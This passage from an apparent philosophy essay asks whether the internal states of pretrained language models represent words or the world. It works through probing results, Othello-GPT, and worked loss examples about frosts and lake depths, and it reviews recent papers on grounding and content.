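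What these networks represented depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With the last 100 positions, linear probes read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, it was the other way round, and probes read the force with an R² of about 0.999. A standard approximation in mechanics suggests why. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is the time between observations, the next position is roughly

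r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions is left with an error proportional to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate predictions.

So training on the same planets obeying the same law can produce different internal states, depending on what else can reduce the error. However, these networks learned from the squared error in a predicted position, not from next-token loss. The researchers also relied on probes, which showed that the networks' states indicated force or the shape of the ellipse, but not that the networks used that information.

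### A direct test of recruitment

A direct test of the credit clause would need to vary how well a state indicates a condition and, separately, how much that condition helps prediction. None of the experiments above does both. An experimenter could freeze a trained network, as before, and retrain only its final links. Suppose one unit in the last layer detects plural subjects. The experimenter could make the unit less reliable by altering its activity in some sentences, and could make the subject less useful for predicting the verb by replacing some verbs in the corpus with "is" or "are" at random, keeping their overall frequencies at 60% and 40%.

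If s is the share of verbs replaced, the earlier formula for the average change in the link to "are" becomes

0.24 × (a − b) × (1 − s)

where a and b are again the shares of plural and singular subjects for which the unit is active.

| Unit | No verbs replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about every subject | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Right about 75% of each kind | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
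| Active at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the unit that is right about every subject still indicates plural subjects perfectly, but this no longer helps the network predict the verb. If the link grew there anyway, indication alone would be enough to make it grow. What the unit indicates could not explain any growth in the bottom row.

For a single link, the table follows from the arithmetic, so the test would be more informative in a network whose weights could all change. In such a network, other units might take over the detector's role, or the detector might persist for other reasons. For example, even if every verb were random, a plural subject would still help to predict words such as "they" and "their". The experimenter would therefore have to change the detector's activity and measure the effect on the verb, because a probe would find the detector whether or not it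 affected the verb.

Another worthwhile experiment would be to take a model that has learned ordinary agreement and train it further on the text with random verbs. A perfect detector's link to "are" should at first weaken by an average of 0.24, as fast as it originally grew, and the detector should lose its influence over the verb. Psychologists do much the same when they stop feeding a rat for pressing the bar and watch whether the pressing fades.

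Othello can be modified to test a case where knowing the discs' colours never helps predict the next move. Players could place a disc on any empty square next to an occupied one, and discs would change colour in the usual way. The colours would still follow from the transcript but would not affect which moves were legal. A network trained on random games under these rules should learn which squares are empty, but learning the colours would not improve its predictions. If probes could read the colours much better than in an untrained network, or if changing the network's representation of them altered its predicted moves, their usefulness for prediction could not explain the result.

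## Whether the loss selects for tracking text or tracking the world

Prediction error may recruit internal states because of what they indicate, but a state can indicate more than one thing. A state that raises the probability of "are" indicates a plural subject, which is part of the text. But researchers also report states in language models that correspond to dates, places and colours. When a model processes a passage about a frozen pond, one of its states may indicate both that there was a frost and that the passage contains certain words. To explain why that state was recruited, a learning theory has to say which of these was the condition F on which the consequences of the output depended.

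### The screening-off argument

The next-token loss depends only on the context, the weights and the actual next token. Given these, no other fact about the world affects the loss or the change in the weights. One fact *screens off* another from an outcome if, given the first, the second doesn't affect the outcome's probability. In this sense, the text screens off the world from the loss during pretraining.

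Suppose that travel guides describe a remote lake as 90 metres deep because their writers all copied one mistaken survey, and that it is really 60 metres deep. Of 1,000 passages that give the depth, 950 give "90" and 50 give "60". A model that can't tell these passages apart minimizes its average loss, at 0.20, by assigning "90" a probability of 0.95 and "60" a probability of 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities would bring it closer to the truth but raise its average loss to 2.85. Both losses would be the same if the lake really were 90 metres deep and the passages were unchanged. By contrast, someone who lowered a weighted line into the water would find the bottom at 60 metres, whatever depth the guides gave.

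Training from the same starting weights would produce the same network in any two worlds that contained the same corpus. According to this argument, the loss can therefore depend only on facts about text, so a state that pretraining recruits can represent only text.

### The switches behind the light

The same argument, that a state can't represent a condition that is screened off, would also imply that the rat's internal state C can't represent anything outside the rat. In Stich's apparatus, switch A turns on the light and closes switch B, which connects the bar to the food. If the rat pressed the bar and B was closed, the light makes no difference to whether the food arrives, so B screens off the light, which Dretske takes C to represent. The rat's taste receptors and stomach screen off B in turn, because anything else that affected them in the same way would have strengthened the same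 connection.

The contingency clause only requires food to be more probable when the rat presses with the light on than with it off; the light needn't affect the food directly. The next-token loss can meet this requirement for a condition in the world. Suppose that diarists write "The pond was frozen" on 95% of the mornings after a frost and on 5% of other mornings, and that otherwise they write "The pond was clear". A model that always gives "frozen" a probability of 0.9 and "clear" 0.1 will have an average loss of 0.22 after a frost and 2.19 on other mornings, because the frost affects which word the diarist writes next.

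Suppose we connect a thermometer to the network so that one unit is active whenever there was a frost the night before the author wrote the passage. Half the nights have a frost, nothing earlier in the diary mentions the weather, and the model starts by giving "frozen" and "clear" a probability of 0.5 each. By the earlier formula, the unit's link to "frozen" grows by an average of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The unit doesn't respond to words, and its link grows because it indicates frost. The next-token loss can therefore recruit an indicator of something outside the text.

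The unit indicates that the diarist will write "frozen", and a critic might say that this is its real content. But the rat's C also indicates that pressing will bring food, and we have no more reason to prefer this kind of content for the unit than for the rat.

### Where the rat and the model differ

A real language model has no thermometer, and its only evidence of a frost is what the author has already written. Its situation corresponds to Stich's apparatus as follows.

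| Role | Skinner box | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What the internal state responds to | The light | Earlier words in the passage |
| What the consequence depends on most directly | Switch B | The next word |
| What makes these two go together | Switch A | What the author is writing about |

This comparison supports content about the world less than it may seem to. Most people would say that C represents the light, which corresponds to the earlier words. Few would say that C represents switch A, which corresponds to the frost. So someone who thinks that the model's state represents frost needs a reason to choose the frost over the earlier words.

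Dretske's reply about the bacteria provides one. A state in a trained model might be active after "There was ice on the inside of the windows", after "The pipes had burst again" and after similar sentences in French. If no particular wording is needed to activate the state, it probably represents something beyond the wording. But as in the case of Fido, the dog who hides from his drunken owner, this doesn't tell us how far beyond. The state could represent that there was a frost, that the author believes there was one, or that the passage describes one.

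These conditions often occur separately in a corpus, because authors make mistakes, tell lies and write novels, whereas the light and the switches in Stich's box always coincide. Suppose that 60% of the passages come from truthful diaries and 40% from novels, where the weather is unrelated to the weather outside the author's window. Suppose also that an earlier sentence in every passage now makes it clear whether there has been a frost in the events described. The thermometer's link to "frozen" would grow by only 0.135 on average, because the novels contribute nothing. The link from a unit that is active whenever the passage describes a frost would grow by 0.225, because it is equally useful in both kinds of text. Once that unit's link had settled, the thermometer's link would grow no further.

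In a corpus that mixes fact and fiction, then, the condition that best explains why such a state gained control is that the passage describes a frost. This is a fact about what the text means, not which words it contains. A learning theory can allow F to be a fact of this kind, even though it depends on what people think, just as it can allow Fido's state to represent his owner's nasty mood. Whether a described event happened can also matter to prediction, because real events, unlike most invented ones, leave consistent traces in texts by many authors. A model that used this difference could have states that track what happened as well as states that track what a passage describes.

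The error about the lake's depth is compatible with the state representing either depth or what texts say about depth. Suppose the state gained its role from mostly accurate passages about the depths of thousands of lakes. If it came to represent depth, the model is wrong about this lake, just as a child who learned the figure from a schoolbook would be. Pretraining won't correct an error that nearly all the texts share, but a system that represents the world can contain uncorrected errors.

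### Linguistic functions and functions that involve the world

Butlin argued in 2021 that a language model's states represent only language. On his view, the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for, so we can work out what they represent by asking what information the system needs. He compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a chatbot designed to diagnose patients and recommend what they should do. The chatbot succeeds if its diagnosis is right, so it needs information about things like the patient's skin. GPT-3 has the purely linguistic function of continuing a text in a likely way, and it seems to need information only about words to do that.

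Butlin doesn't think GPT-3's ability to answer many trivia questions shows that it represents the facts. It might correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because we can expect the model to repeat common misconceptions. People may use the model as a source of facts, but that use can't give its states content if it had no influence on how the model was made.

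The argument is persuasive for a much-repeated sentence about the kings of England, but weaker as a general claim, because a linguistic task may require information about something other than language. Knowing whether there was a frost, for example, helps predict whether a diarist will write "frozen". Similarly, the frog's visual system exists because it helped earlier frogs leave descendants, but its signal represents something about flies, not descendants. A system's function restricts what its parts represent only by determining what helps the system perform that function. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that a model trained to predict words must therefore be unable to represent the world.

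Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate the function that Butlin describes from others that a model may have. A language model's *proximate function* is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on language. Its *ultimate functions* are the broader goals it serves by predicting tokens, and success at these may depend on the world, as it does when the goal is to describe the world accurately. The journal version (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about that thing.

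The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The world people live in affects how they use language, so a model trained on text has indirect causal links to what the text is about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think preference tuning, the later training based on people's rankings of a model's answers, most clearly meets the second condition. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, training favours states that help the model to be accurate, and accuracy depends on the world.

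Pretraining has no such judges, so the argument has to appeal to compression. A model that can't memorise its corpus has to predict it more efficiently, and in some domains the most efficient way is to track the hidden variables that generated the text, such as the positions of pieces in a game. Training that favours better prediction then also favours states that carry information about those variables. Coelho Mollo and Millière confine this argument to limited domains. In a later summary for a philosophy blog, they say they make it "more tentatively" than the argument from preference tuning, and that it is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games.

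The word "ultimate" suits preference tuning better than pretraining. When judges reward accuracy, the model produces certain tokens as a means to accuracy, whereas in pretraining it tracks a hidden variable as a means to predicting the token. This restricts the argument without defeating it. A means can have a function too, as a heart does, but training gives a state the function of tracking a variable only as far as this helps with prediction.

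The comparison with the rat makes sense of the restriction to formal domains. In Othello, the moves determine the colour of every disc, so the transcript and the board always match. But this also makes it less clear that Othello-GPT's states represent anything beyond the text. It learned from games of random legal moves, which needed no physical board, and we could describe the "board" as a convenient summary of the transcript. The best evidence against this description is that changing the states changed the predictions in the right way even for boards that no legal game can produce. No legal transcript leads to such a board, so the altered states can't be a summary of one. It is more natural to say that each state records the colour of a disc and that the network can combine these records in new ways.

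In arithmetic, and in computer programs printed with their output, what the text describes fixes what should come next. Most writing isn't like this, and the argument from compression weakens as the text depends more on what authors believe, invent or choose to leave out.

### Which distinctions lower the loss

We can state more exactly which facts about the world help with prediction. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers a code X that sorts possible states of the world into groups. A predictor knows the context and the group, but not which state in the group is the actual one. The lowest average loss it can achieve is

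H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, C the context and W the state of the world. The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the predictor knew the state of the world. The second is the amount by which learning that state would help a predictor that already knows the context and the group. Dalla Riva proves that the second term is zero if and only if the code puts two states in the same group only when they give the next token the same probabilities in practically every training context.

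In the diary example, a code that separates frosty nights from others achieves a loss of 0.20. A code that merges them leaves the predictor with a probability of one half for each word and a loss of 0.69, so merging raises the loss by 0.49. If the diarists write in the same way whether it was −5°C or −6°C, merging these two temperatures does not change the loss. A model could still keep them apart, but a preference for simpler codes would lead it to merge them.

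This result corrects both sides. Differences in the world can affect which code is best, so the loss does depend on the world, but differences that never show up in the text have no effect on it. The result also doesn't settle what a state's content is. Each group that the best code distinguishes corresponds to a different pattern of next-token probabilities, so a state that indicates the group also indicates the pattern, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either as the content.

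The theorem also assumes that the code can depend directly on the state of the world, as the imaginary thermometer does, while an ordinary language model has to infer that state from the context. Dalla Riva tested the formula on small transformers trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The "state of the world" in these experiments was the language of the passage, which is itself a fact about text.

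### Matching the structure of the world

Some researchers look instead for content about the world in similarities of structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) begins with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually answers one of them in the other's place. Bender and Koller think the octopus may send sensible replies about coconuts without being able to represent a coconut. Most people who share this intuition would say the same about a language model, which also has contact only with messages.

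But a system can match the structure of something it has never encountered. In one study that Williams discusses, researchers gave language models colour words and measured the distances between the resulting patterns of activation. These distances matched the distances between the colours in a standard colour space, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation, because structural matches are very easy to find. Like Shea, he requires the system to use the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

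Williams points out that the activations might match the colours only because they match the way people use colour words, and this usage matches the colours. The match with usage alone could then explain the model's success.

Cases where similarity in usage and similarity in colour diverge can provide evidence about which one the model tracks. Ivory and cream are very similar colours, but people write about ivory with elephants and piano keys, and about cream with coffee and cakes. The loss favours activations that keep the two words apart, so here the model succeeds by matching usage. In a passage about mixing paint, though, the similarity of the colours may help predict the next word, and an intervention on the activations could test whether the model uses that similarity. Williams thinks that content about the world is a live empirical possibility, which seems right, but the answer may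 differ from one state to another and even between two uses of the same word.

### Whether the states answer to the truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept for the sake of argument that a pretrained model's states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining rain on a dry day is not a mistake. A pretrained model's states are supposed to help it give the right probabilities to the next token. Perhaps the easiest way to learn a corpus is to build a simple but inaccurate picture of the world, which would still do everything that training requires. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the model's states aren't beliefs, because they are supposed to fit the data whether or not they are true.

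However, natural selection doesn't reward animals for having true beliefs as such either. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, an animal may do best if it often falsely detects predators, because missing a real one could kill it. So a difference between what is useful and what is true doesn't show that truth is the wrong standard for a state, unless it shows the same for animals' states.

A learning theory also has trouble making sense of a picture that is false but always helps. If a state was recruited because it correlated with certain features of the texts, or of what they describe, those features are the best candidates for its content. For example, the orbit-predicting networks with access to a hundred positions represented the planet's ellipse better than the force on it. The simpler explanation is that they mostly represented something other than the force, so we wouldn't say they had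 a false but useful representation of it. Hofweber and colleagues need a theory of content on which the picture's false content doesn't depend on what the picture is useful for, but they leave the matter open.

Their argument succeeds if a state can be a belief only when training rewards truth for its own sake. They think fine-tuning can do this by rewarding truthful answers. But the world affects fine-tuning only through the judge's score, just as it affects pretraining only through the next token. Judges who have read the travel guides will reward the model for saying that the lake is 90 metres deep. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, accordingly concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. So anyone who thinks preference tuning can give states content about the world can't reject pretraining merely because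 other people's words come between the model and the facts. A judge asked about accuracy may follow the facts more closely than an author writing for some other purpose, but this is a difference of degree.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives another reason to doubt that preference tuning makes the difference. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content, since even quite simple animals have states with content. This answers the objection, but it also means that the small part truth plays in pretraining doesn't by itself prevent pretraining from giving a model's states content about the world.

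### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection, but asks what standard it applies. A frog whose detector misses flies goes hungry, so the frog's success depends on the same flies that the detector represents. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language. Authors and raters have had contact with the world, and training uses the results of that contact, but the model has had none. In Cojocariu's terms, the model's selection history *borrows* a connection to the world.

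He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is active while the fly is there and stops when it leaves, which is coupling. But fires are only among the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote some of its training text. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Going outside without protection would kill them, so the way they talk soon changes. The model's output still includes suggestions to step outside for fresh air, and will until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

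This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the frog's momentary activity against the model's lasting weights. The frog's neural connections also stay the same when the fly leaves, and the model's activations change with each prompt. If a settler writes that a dust storm has begun, the storm changes the activations through her words. The bad advice doesn't show that the model's states lack content about the world either. A frog in a laboratory keeps snapping at pellets, and many philosophers would say that its signal is wrong, not that it is about nothing. If the model's states were only about the texts it learned from, they would be as accurate on Mars as on Earth.

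The point about borrowing is more serious. People who learn about uranium from books have also handled stones and metals, and they have other thoughts whose content doesn't depend on testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world. Whether the difference matters depends on why a theory would require a system to have its own contact with the world.

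For Cojocariu, it matters because the frog's success is success *for the frog*, which has to eat to stay alive. This is close to the receptivity clause's demand for something like hunger, which pretraining clearly doesn't satisfy. But if a state can't represent anything unless its success serves one of the system's own needs, the model's states can't represent text either. The argument therefore supports the view that pretraining produces no content at all, rather than the view that the states represent words but not the world.

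### Content about text

Several philosophers hold this intermediate view. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the activations of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any implicit beliefs language models may have are about statistical correlations between the tokens in their training data. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model as a whole represents its subject in the way a scientific model does, and that this subject is a class of appropriate linguistic production that the model's makers have constructed.

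Taken literally, the claim about statistics doesn't fit a theory based on indicators. How often "keys" and "are" appear together in a corpus is the same whichever sentence the model is processing, whereas an activation is present in some sentences and absent in others. The activation can instead indicate something about the current passage, such as that its subject is plural, or that it belongs to a kind of passage that often continues with "are". The corpus statistics explain why the activation has its effect, so in Dretske's terms they are part of the structuring cause, not the content.

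Pretraining could give a model states that represent things in the sense a learning theory requires, even if they represented only text. A sentence's subject is singular or plural whether or not the model detects it, so a unit that fails to detect the plural in "The keys to the cabinet" makes a mistake. Similarly, a person who sets type in a language she can't read has beliefs about letters, and some of them may be false. The screening-off argument also doesn't apply to grammatical features, because the text that screens off the world includes them.

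If the model's states represented text rather than the world, we couldn't explain its giving the right depth for a hundred lakes by saying that it represents those lakes correctly. We would have to say that it correctly represents how passages about them continue, and that those passages are mostly accurate. This explanation is quite good, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system doesn't need states directed at the world to be competent in matters that concern it, at least where the competence is understanding. The two explanations differ about the lake that everyone gets wrong. The model's answer of 90 metres is its own mistake if its states represent depth, but if they represent what travel guides say, only the surveyor made a mistake.
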